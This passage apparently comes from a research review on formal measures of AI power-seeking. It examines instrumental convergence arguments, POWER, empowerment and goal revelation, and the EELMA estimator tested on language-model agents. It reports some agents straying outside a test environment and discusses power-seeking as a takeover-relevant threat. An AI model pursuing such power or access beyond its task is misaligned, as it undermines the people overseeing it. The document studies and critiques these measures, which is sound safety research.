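With some idealisation, these results apply to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get the same one by doing nothing. The results also apply to free information, which the agent can always ignore.

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also cover what agents will give up for power. If a more powerful position expands an agent's options in every direction, almost any agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so the conditions in the table will rarely hold exactly.

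Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. In one example, there are four possible outcomes, and an agent gets a utility of 1 from each outcome it likes and 0 from the rest. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes can expect a utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that likes only one can expect 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The better position therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, which an observer who knows nothing about its goals can't tell.

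This difficulty matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would value that position at least nearly as highly as any other. Most would be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. If many agents keep each other in check and none has a realistic chance of such power, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do. Tarsney writes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason for concern.

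An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring to one another, one person has the power to get a topping only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would be a convergent goal.

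## How well empowerment tracks the ability to achieve goals

The theorems about reward-seeking agents rely on POWER, the best value an agent could get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. Empowerment doesn't involve rewards. The two measures often rank situations in the same order, but not always. If they always did, empowerment, which is measured in bits, could stand in for an agent's ability to achieve goals, and arguments about what most goals favour would apply to empowerment too.

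### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and does not reflect how much the agent discounts later rewards. They describe an environment in which the result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor with four rooms and must move at every step, either from the corridor into a room or from a room back to the corridor. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four rooms, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. After an even number it is back in the corridor whatever it chose, which gives 0 bits. The value keeps alternating however long the horizon is. POWER has a definite value here, which is 0.65 for a very patient robot and uniform random rewards, because the robot spends half its time in the best of the four rooms, worth 0.8 on average,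 and half in the corridor, worth 0.5.

Turner and colleagues also describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control. For example, suppose a robot in either of two buildings passes through one of two rooms and then stays permanently at one of two desks. In the fixed-route building, the left room leads only to the left desk and the right room only to the right desk. In the free-route building, each room leads to both desks. In both buildings, the robot can choose between two rooms one step ahead and between two desks at any later step, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But if the rewards are in the left room and at the right desk, the robot can collect both only in the free-route building. With uniform random rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, POWER is 0.67 in the free-route building and 0.62 in the fixed-route one.

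Both problems come from measuring the outcome at a single moment. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring empowerment over whole trajectories instead, as the version based on directed information does. This version gives 2 bits in the free-route building, where the robot can take four paths, and 1 bit in the fixed-route building, where it can take two. In the corridor, the total rises by 2 bits on every odd step and never falls, so the average approaches 1 bit per step.

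*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a different version, which measures information about the state at a random later time, as effective empowerment does. For the robot in the corridor, this value approaches 1 bit as the discount factor approaches 1. It still cannot distinguish the two buildings, because the state at a single time shows either the room or the desk, never both.

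Neither repair removes a more basic disagreement between empowerment and POWER, which can rank two states in opposite orders even when the agent makes only one choice. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach two final states with one from which it can reach three, but less reliably. Suppose a robot can go to either of two rooms with certainty and stay there. Its empowerment is 1 bit and its POWER is 0.67. Another robot can aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the intended room only 85% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. This second robot has lower empowerment (0.83 bits) but higher POWER (0.69).

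The reversal happens because errors reduce information much faster than they reduce reward. With perfect aim, the robot with three rooms would have 1.58 bits and a POWER of 0.75. An error rate of 15% removes almost half of the bits, but the robot still usually ends up in the room it chose, and the wrong room is often worth something. Errors lower empowerment by making the robot's choices harder for an observer to tell apart, but they affect expected reward only by changing how often the robot ends up in each room.

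### Individual power and goal revelation

POWER is an average over rewards that can be attached to any state. Another way to measure ability is to start from a list of particular goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's individual power in state s as

W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the candidate goals. C(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and it can include a discount for delay. The formula follows from a set of axioms. For example, adding a goal that the person cannot attain must not change the result, and it must not matter which goals are the attainable ones.

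Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, individual power is higher when a person can attain goals reliably. Suppose ζ is 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an individual power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If they can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, they can attain any one of four goals with probability ½. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so their individual power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always shows which option the person chose.

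A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of individual power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops an earlier form of this metric and notes that it has the same range of values as empowerment and equals it in edge cases. For example, if each of the eight places that the delivery robot in the corridor can reach with a keycard counts as a goal, both measures give 3 bits.

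Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the resulting trajectory. An observer starts out considering all N candidate goals equally likely, then watches the trajectory. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal, so it cannot exceed log₂ N.

Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

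B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

Here G is the goal, ξ is the trajectory and A is the person's actions. B(s) is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from individual power. I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and E(s) is whole-trajectory empowerment.

The inequality on the left comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. The theorem assumes that no trajectory satisfies two goals, so this rule never gives two answers. If the person usually attains the goal they pursue, the observer is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be if they are rarely wrong. It gives

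B = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^W / N

where e is the highest error rate consistent with the person's individual power and H(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability. If e is no better than random guessing, B is 0. With two goals, each attainable 90% of the time, and ζ set to 1 (which the theorem allows), e is 0.1 and B is 0.53 bits. If the person can attain every goal with certainty, B reaches its maximum of log₂ N.

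The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so a trajectory cannot contain more information about the goal than the actions put into it. Proving this requires directed information, because people also react to what happens. Suppose the state changes at random and the person's only action is to report whether it matches their goal. The trajectory alone contains no information about the goal, but the trajectory and the report together do. Ordinary mutual information does not distinguish this reaction from influence.

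The difference between directed information and goal revelation comes from behaviour that the person's goal does not explain, such as experiments and random choices. The two are equal for someone who pursues each goal in a fixed way. This also explains why the delivery robot's effective empowerment was 0 bits when the state included the address on the parcel and 2.32 bits when it did not. Goal revelation is 2.32 bits because it treats the address as a goal hidden from the observer.

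The right-hand inequality holds for the same reason that effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment. Here, the actual behaviour is the person's behaviour averaged over their possible goals.

The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on ability. If a robot's goal could be any of eight rooms and it has 1 bit of empowerment, its average chance of reaching its goal is at most about 63%. But high empowerment does not guarantee any ability to achieve goals, because each quantity in the chain can be high while the one to its left is zero.

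### Useless switches and scrambled buttons

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to be in one of four rooms and a robot that controls what the person's actions do. The example also includes a board with seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals. The person has three steps.

The robot can make the switches work and block the way to the rooms. At each step, the person then has eight effective options: flip one of the seven switches or do nothing. They can produce 8³ = 512 different trajectories, so their empowerment is 9 bits. But they cannot achieve any of their goals. One also cannot tell from their behaviour which room they want, because attempts to enter a room have no effect.

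The robot can instead open the way to the rooms and freeze the switches. The person can then enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout, giving 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. They can attain every goal with certainty, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would still choose the switches. Adding more switches or steps widens the difference in empowerment without limit.

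Using the original definition, which depends only on the final state, does not help. Three steps are enough to flip any set of up to three switches, giving 64 possible arrangements, or 6 bits. With the rooms open, the person can end up in any of five places, or 2.32 bits.

POWER can fail in the same way. If every state, including every arrangement of the switches, gets an independent uniform random reward, a very patient person has a POWER of 0.99 with the switches and 0.83 with the rooms. The rooms score higher only if the analyst restricts the rewards to what the person might care about. The failure therefore comes from ignoring which outcomes matter, which measures based on rewards also do when they treat all states alike.

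A separate example shows that revealing a goal is different from attaining it. A person has two possible goals and a button for each. Pressing a button produces its outcome 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a failure that looks the same for both buttons. An observer learns the goal unless the attempt fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wiring and the person keeps pressing the old buttons. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from either outcome, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of attaining their goal falls from 90% to zero.

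The swap does not change empowerment either, because the person's actions influence the outcome as much as before. Whether this is a failure depends on how the person reacts. Someone who discovered the swap could press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. Heitzig and Potham's individual power falls to its minimum only because it uses a model of how the person actually behaves. POWER assumes optimal behaviour, so it would not change. Scrambled controls are therefore a serious problem for people who cannot find out how the controls work and a smaller one for an agent that learns quickly, whereas learning does not make useless switches any more useful.

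### How often the measures agree

To see how often the problems in these examples occur, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve it.

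On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, of which individual power guaranteed 0.274 bits. The order in the theorem held in every state. Within an environment, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.751. Kendall's τ is 1 if two measures put every pair of states in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. If there are no ties, 0.751 means that roughly seven pairs in eight are in the same order.

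Empowerment's correlation with B is more relevant to the ability to achieve goals, because in this simulation B always ranks states in the same order as individual power. That correlation was lower, at 0.581, which means the two measures ordered roughly four in five pairs of states the same way.

In 57.8% of environments, the same state out of 50 ranked highest for both empowerment and goal revelation. Two unrelated rankings would agree on the top state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. When the two measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

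These results are probably close to the best case. Every outcome was a goal, unlike the useless switches, and the person knew what each action did. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that adding outcomes that aren't goals, or having a person who doesn't know what the actions do, could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from a correlation of 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions. Real environments have far more outcomes, most of which matter to nobody.

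### From a person's power to an AI's

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues wrote about the power of a person whom a robot is trying to help. Applying their theorem to an AI system's own power is an inference, but the mathematics allows it. The proof requires an agent, human or not, with a hidden goal and a way of acting on each possible goal, in surroundings that respond in a fixed way to its actions.

The inputs are hard to choose. An assistant's designers can often list what its users might want, such as opening a file or getting to a room. To calculate an AI system's individual power, however, an analyst would have to list goals the system might have, including ones its developers did not intend, and predict how well it would pursue each one. The theorem also assumes that everyone sees the full state, that the agent has one goal at a time, and that success or failure is clear within a fixed number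 of steps. A plan to gain influence slowly might not meet those conditions.

Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, which makes it attractive for studying an agent whose goals are unknown. The drawback, as the switch board shows, is that it counts outcomes whether or not they matter. An AI system with write access to an enormous scratch file could have very high empowerment if the analyst's description of the state includes the file's contents. Gaining the ability to approve its own requests for money might add only 1 bit. Leaving the scratch file out of the state would fix the comparison, but it requires a judgement about which outcomes matter, and that judgement is much of what a list of goals would have provided.

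### Does empowerment guarantee reward?

A different kind of argument links empowerment to the reward an agent earns on average. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proposes the bound

√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here E is the agent's effective empowerment in nats, J is the average value it obtains over random reward functions, and e is Euler's number, about 2.72. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher value. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Rearranging the formula gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average value J.

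The original bound concerns a person whom a robot is helping. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* applies it to a language model acting alone, and uses it to motivate the hypothesis that empowerment is a proxy for general capability. The argument assumes that:

- the reward function is drawn uniformly from all ways of dividing a fixed total among the states;
- the agent has some chance of reaching every state;
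- the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value;
- the horizon is very long.

The proof has two steps. The first is that, far enough in the future, the agent's state depends on its policy and no longer on any particular early action, so an early action can be informative about the distant future only by revealing which reward the agent is pursuing. The second is that an agent whose actions reveal its reward must be choosing better than chance, and so must be earning some reward.

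The first stage excludes choices that the agent cannot undo. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between two one-way lifts. The choice fixes its floor forever, so it has about 1 bit of effective empowerment over even the distant future. But the coin toss doesn't depend on the robot's reward, and choosing at random earns no more than average. The assumption that every state is reachable from the start does not rule out such a choice. Excluding irreversible choices is a serious limitation for studying power-seeking, because a patient agent's POWER can change most when it makes them.

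The published proof of the second stage has a gap. A lemma shows that if all values lie between 0 and 1, an agent's actions can carry at most (β/e)² nats of information about its reward. The proof then multiplies this limit by the square of the agent's expected value, which the lemma does not justify. Suppose one of 1,000 buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. With β = 1, an agent that knows which button gives the reward presses it only 0.27% of the time. Its choice carries about 0.001 nats about which button that is, but the proof's limit is only about 0.000001.

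The version for language models adds a bonus to J for unpredictable behaviour, equal to the entropy of the policy divided by β. In the example with the buttons, the bonus is large enough to satisfy the inequality, but it then makes up more than 99.9% of J. We can therefore infer very little from a minimum for J about how well the agent performs its task.

Even if the bound held as stated, it wouldn't predict power-seeking. It would show that an agent with high effective empowerment earns a good average reward, but predicting power-seeking requires the converse, that an agent earning a good reward has or seeks high empowerment. The delivery robot that always goes to office 3, for example, earns every reward available to it with zero effective empowerment. The guarantee also weakens as β rises and the agent gets better at choosing. With 1 bit of effective empowerment, the minimum for J is 0.23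 when β is 10 and 0.02 when β is 100.

Ji and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming that the agent chooses imperfectly or has a very long horizon. In their model, an agent first learns a set of skills, which are policies it can follow from a given starting state. It then receives a random reward function and uses the skill that earns the most reward. If the rewards of the states are independent and none is favoured in advance, the average reward of the best skill is at least about half of the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of skill and the later state. The scale of the rewards depends on the number of states. In this setting, a state with high empowerment is a good starting point for an agent that does not yet know its reward function.

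In one of their grid worlds, the agent starts in a hallway with a key at the top that gives access to other parts of the grid. An agent that accumulates empowerment picks up the key and then moves to the middle of the room, where it can carry out the largest number of distinguishable skills. An agent that expected to receive any one of many tasks would have good reason to do the same, but once it knew its task, it might not need the key or the central position.

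Ji and colleagues emphasise that their result also guarantees only a minimum. A state with more empowerment can still be worse for adapting to a new reward, as the robots with two and three rooms show. The guarantee no longer holds if some states matter more than others, because the agent's control may be over states that don't matter.

It also fails when states are continuous and rewards change smoothly between them. Suppose a robot arm can place its tip at any of a million distinguishable points within one millimetre. That gives it almost 20 bits of empowerment, but if the reward hardly changes over that millimetre, being able to choose between the points adds almost no reward. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit in such cases while its benefit shrinks towards zero.

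### AIXI and a bound that becomes tight

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, also maximises empowerment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, weighs each one by its prior plausibility and by how well it fits the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, though no real computer could run it. They conclude that power-seeking can arise directly from curiosity as well as from the usefulness of power for other goals.

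They reach this conclusion through Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of candidate policies, ζ, and updates the weights according to how well each policy predicted what it did. (This ζ has nothing to do with the exponent in individual power.) Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that penalises differences between the mixture and the optimal policy, π*. They then show that the same term appears in a variational form of empowerment:

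variational empowerment = mutual information − gap between π* and ζ

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, summed over future steps. It is never negative, and it shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI learns and its mixture approaches the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum and that an agent gains control as a result of optimising its policy.

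The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on the mutual information, just as Mohamed and Rezende's decoder gives a lower bound on empowerment. When the gap closes, the bound equals the mutual information, but the mutual information may not have increased and may be small. Likewise, training a better decoder can improve an estimate of a robot's empowerment without giving the robot more control.

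Suppose the best policy is always to go to office 3. Before learning, the mixture gives that action a probability of one half, so the gap is 1 bit. After learning, the gap is zero. The optimal policy is deterministic, so the agent's actions carry 0 bits of mutual information throughout. Variational empowerment therefore rises from −1 bit to its maximum of 0 without any increase in mutual information.

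AIXI chooses as in this example, taking the best action and randomising at most between ties. Hayashi and Takahashi's appendix allows the optimal policy to be deterministic. Elsewhere they replace it with a randomised version that chooses better actions more often. The mutual information can then be positive, but its size depends on the rewards and the environment, and closing the gap doesn't increase the mutual information.

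They also define the mutual information in two inconsistent ways. They introduce it as empowerment, which uses the action probabilities that maximise it, but then substitute the probabilities from the optimal policy. This gives the information the agent's actions actually carry, which is closer to effective empowerment. Empowerment itself is a property of the agent's situation, and improving the agent's predictions of its own behaviour doesn't affect it.

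To seek power, an agent would have to go beyond having control in one situation and choose situations that offer more of it. The gap closes whichever situations the agent chooses. If AIXI's reward came from sitting in the charging bay, Self-AIXI would learn to sit there and would predict its own behaviour perfectly. Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires reaching states with more control, but this is the instrumental convergence thesis again, and their equation adds no new support for it.

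They also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. An agent that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with many, but this example assumes that motive, which the argument was supposed to derive from the pursuit of reward. AIXI would choose the region with more actions if it expected more total reward there, which would depend on its reward function.

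## Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

The proposed bound linking effective empowerment to average reward has a gap in its proof, so the claim that empowerment tracks a language model's abilities depends on measurement. A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation, such as a web page, and writes an action, such as a click on a link. The same situation can be worded in countless ways, and nobody has a table of how likely each action is to lead to each later page. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner present EELMA, an estimator for such agents. The work began at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, it was motivated by concern that such agents might start to seek power and by the lack of any practical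 way to measure how much power they had.

### From a text log to a number of bits

EELMA needs only a record of what the agent read and did. It works as follows.

1. Record many runs and divide them into triples: an observation, the action the agent took next, and an observation from later in the same run. The gap between the two observations is random, usually short and occasionally long.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A small trainable network compresses each list to 32 numbers.
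3. Train a predictor that receives the first observation and the action. Its task is to pick out the true later observation from a batch of 256, where the wrong answers come from other runs.
4. Train another predictor on the same task without giving it the action.
5. For each triple, take the score that the predictor with the action gives to the true later observation, and subtract the score from the predictor without it. The average difference is the estimate.

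Researchers call this contrastive training. If it works perfectly, each score shows how much more likely the later observation is after this input than in general. With s for the first observation, a for the action and s* for the later observation,

score with action = log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s*)] + c₁

score without action = log [P(s* | s) / P(s*)] + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Subtracting removes P(s*) and leaves

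log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)] + c₁ − c₂

Apart from the constants, the average of this quantity is the mutual information between the action and the later observation. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the corridor for the mail room or the charging bay equally often. A predictor can give the right room a probability of 1 if it is given the action, but only ½ otherwise. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the mutual information is the base-2 logarithm of 2, or 1 bit.

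### What the estimate measures and where it can go wrong

EELMA estimates effective empowerment because it takes its probabilities from what the agent did, without searching for ones that would give a higher value. The entropy of the policy limits the estimate, so the runs have to contain some variety. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner drew starting positions and goals at random in their games, and in their web experiments they added goals written by language models.

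Varying the goals can bias the estimate, because a goal influences both an agent's early actions and its later ones. In one of the games, the agent's instructions state the goal, but the observations list only the positions of the agent and some boxes. Suppose the delivery robot turns left because its parcel is for an office on that side. The turn is evidence of the destination, which also guides all the robot's later choices. A predictor given the turn will therefore forecast the robot's final location better, even if the robot could have turned back a moment later without penalty. The estimate then attributes the effects of later choices to the turn. A log of behaviour can't rule out this kind of common cause, which also linked the parked robot to the wet floor.

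An estimate of mutual information can be negative, even though the true value never is. The logarithm is negative whenever the action made the observed outcome less likely than it would otherwise have been. In an exact calculation, the positive terms at least balance the negative ones, but with few samples or an inaccurate predictor, the average can be below zero. Song and colleagues explain their negative estimates this way and advise caution in interpreting them.

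Some bias also remains after training, because the constants c₁ and c₂ may differ, and any difference shifts the estimate. Subtracting one learned score from another does not guarantee a lower bound, although Song and colleagues describe the estimate as one. If the predictor without the action is worse than it should be, the difference between the scores grows and the estimate can be too high. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of contrastive bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. On the web, the current page alone may often be enough to pick out the right continuation. Training then does little to make the predictor with the action learn what the action adds.

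### Checks in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two text-based games that are small enough to calculate empowerment directly, by counting how often each action led to each later state. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one, which allows 81 arrangements. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played Gridworld, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi.

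EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation. They also varied across situations as expected. In Gridworld, they were very low when immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, they were higher when the disks were spread over several rods than when they were all on one, where only the top disk can move. Legal moves scored higher than illegal ones, which change nothing.

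These checks show that EELMA can recover a statistic from text, but not that the statistic measures what the agent's actions cause. The direct calculation also relies on recorded behaviour, so any error that hidden goals introduce would affect both it and EELMA's estimate.

Song and colleagues also had a small language model reword the game observations, so that the same position appeared in many different sentences. The direct calculation treats each wording as a separate state, and it should fail. EELMA should cope, because its embeddings give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The average estimates, in bits, were:

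| Method and text | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation, original text | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, original text | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Direct calculation, reworded text | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, reworded text | 0.155 | 0.025 |

EELMA worked well despite the rewording in Gridworld but lost almost all of the signal in Tower of Hanoi. A separate comparison in the same paper gives a typical error of 0.127 bits per state for the reworded Tower of Hanoi, slightly lower than for the original text. That is hard to reconcile with an average estimate that is 0.27 bits too low. Song and colleagues conclude in an appendix that EELMA is only partly robust to rewording, and that its performance depends on whether the new text preserves the details of the position. Web pages also vary in wording, and no direct calculation is available there to reveal a similar failure.

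The choice of embedding model also affected accuracy. In the reworded Gridworld, the smallest of three models gave the lowest error, 0.034 bits. Light retraining of one model halved its error, but heavier retraining made the estimator collapse.

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment did not work as a shortcut. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received the definition of empowerment and a summary of the recorded moves, and its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. But the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, with 9 or 10 for nearly complete control, while empowerment is measured in bits, so the two were on different scales.

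### Empowerment and performance in the games

Song and colleagues next changed the agents and compared estimated empowerment with the reward each agent earned. The reward was discounted, so a success counted for less the more steps it took.

Removing the prompt's instruction to reason in writing before acting made the largest difference, lowering estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. Across these changes, agents with higher estimates generally earned more reward.

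When Song and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, the agents earned less reward, and their effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, as computed with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Comparing the two values distinguishes how much control was possible in a game from how much the agents exercised.

The results suggest that effective empowerment can indicate competence when agents fail by repeating useless moves. An agent that keeps walking into a box earns nothing and doesn't influence what it observes next. The games provide less evidence about agents that already play well and differ in what they choose to do.

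### Browsing the web

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: GitLab (a site for software projects), Reddit (a discussion forum), an online shop, and Shopping Admin (a shop's management pages). They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3) and Qwen2.5-32B. Each OpenAI model attempted about 180 tasks in every domain except Reddit, where it attempted about 105.

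GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment of the OpenAI models in every domain, from 0.46 bits in Shopping Admin to 0.71 in Reddit. It also earned the highest discounted reward in every domain except the shop. Song and colleagues report that empowerment and reward had correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, but that the relationship was flat in the shop.

They label these figures as rank correlations, but the figures match the ordinary (Pearson) correlations calculated from the published averages for the three OpenAI models. Each figure therefore rests on three points. Three points from two independent, normally distributed quantities give a correlation of at least 0.94, positive or negative, about 22% of the time.

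The result also depends on how one measures performance. The table shows correlations calculated from the same published averages, first with discounted reward and then with the share of tasks completed.

| Domain | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

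The two measures differ mainly because of o3. In the Reddit domain, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but successful runs averaged about 20 steps for o3 and 14 for GPT-4o. Estimated empowerment was 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. In these domains, the estimate tracked how quickly the agents succeeded more closely than how often they did. The figure of −0.99 for the shop comes from models that completed similar numbers of tasks (24, 28 and 29 of 187), so it should be interpreted cautiously.

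Song and colleagues suggest that agents in the shop could already navigate the site and failed because they reasoned poorly about prices. The relationship may also be flat because the three models earned almost the same discounted reward there, between 0.059 and 0.070, which left little variation for empowerment to explain.

Across all four models and all four domains, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. With 16 model-domain pairs, it would need to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Empowerment still correlated more strongly with reward than five simpler statistics did. The best of these, which measured how widely and evenly the agent spread its visits over states, had a correlation of 0.16.

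Qwen explains little of the drop from 0.83 or more to 0.39. The pooled rank correlation is still only 0.43 when calculated from the published averages for the OpenAI models alone. The sites differ in how much an action changes the next page and in how hard the tasks are. GPT-4o, for example, had much higher estimated empowerment on Reddit than on Shopping Admin but earned less reward on Reddit. A difference in estimated empowerment between two websites is therefore poor evidence of a difference in competence.

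### High scores without success

In 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside addresses, more than twice the rate of any other model. Over half of those visits were to the real Reddit, which suggests that the model confused the test copy with the original site. Leaving did nothing for its tasks, but it still received a high empowerment score. An outside page looks very different from anything in the test environment, so knowing that the agent took an action leading there makes its later observations much easier to predict. The score is therefore a misleading measure of competence, although it does reflect the agent's influence on what it observed next.

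A similar problem arose in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with performance. In the retail tasks, the smaller models completed very few tasks but had high empowerment scores because they made many different kinds of invalid request. If each faulty request returns its own error message, the later text shows which request the agent made, so an agent that fails in many different ways can score higher than one that repeats the same mistake.

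The useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example had the same effect in theory. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, also warn that an agent can gain empowerment by changing "controllable but meaningless variables". They trained agents to maximise empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and counted only changes to what the agent was carrying. They left out health and hunger because control over those would include the ability to get hurt. Leaving error messages out of the observations would be a comparable remedy for the retail tasks, but someone would have to decide in advance that the messages don't matter.

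### The login experiment

WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. Song and colleagues switched this off for Shopping Admin, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in before starting its task. They describe the page as hidden, but the agent's instructions included the page's address and the fact that it contained credentials.

GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. Song and colleagues then used EELMA to estimate empowerment for each action in which GPT-4o typed a username or password. They averaged the estimates within each run and then across runs, getting 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. Logging in carried no reward, and EELMA used no list of target actions.

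If every entry counts equally, the averages are 0.365 bits for 702 valid entries and −0.127 for 287 invalid ones. These divide as follows:

| What the agent typed | Valid entries | Invalid entries |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458 entries) | 0.170 bits (22 entries) |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244 entries) | −0.152 bits (265 entries) |

Only the difference for passwords was statistically significant, and there were very few invalid usernames to compare. Song and colleagues suggest that the password matters more because a correct username is useless with the wrong password. But valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, which this explanation doesn't predict. One possible reason is that an agent that types the right username has probably read the page with the credentials, so it will probably type the right password next. The username would then predict a successful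 login even though it isn't enough to cause one. When the agent types the password, the login page may already show the correct username, so the password would add less to the prediction.

The estimate for a single action also doesn't show whether the agent gained or lost control. It is high when the action's consequences differ from what usually follows in that situation. A rare entry that permanently locked the account could also score high, because the pages that followed would be easy to tell apart from the usual ones. To confirm a gain, one would have to compare the agent's empowerment before and after the login.

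The assigned task required the agent to log in, and the agent had permission to use the credentials. The empowerment estimate would be the same if the agent had stolen the password, as long as logging in led to the same pages. The experiment therefore shows that EELMA can pick out actions that give an agent access, but not that GPT-4o sought access it was not supposed to have. Song and colleagues write that the results can detect "pivotal power-seeking behaviors", but they acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

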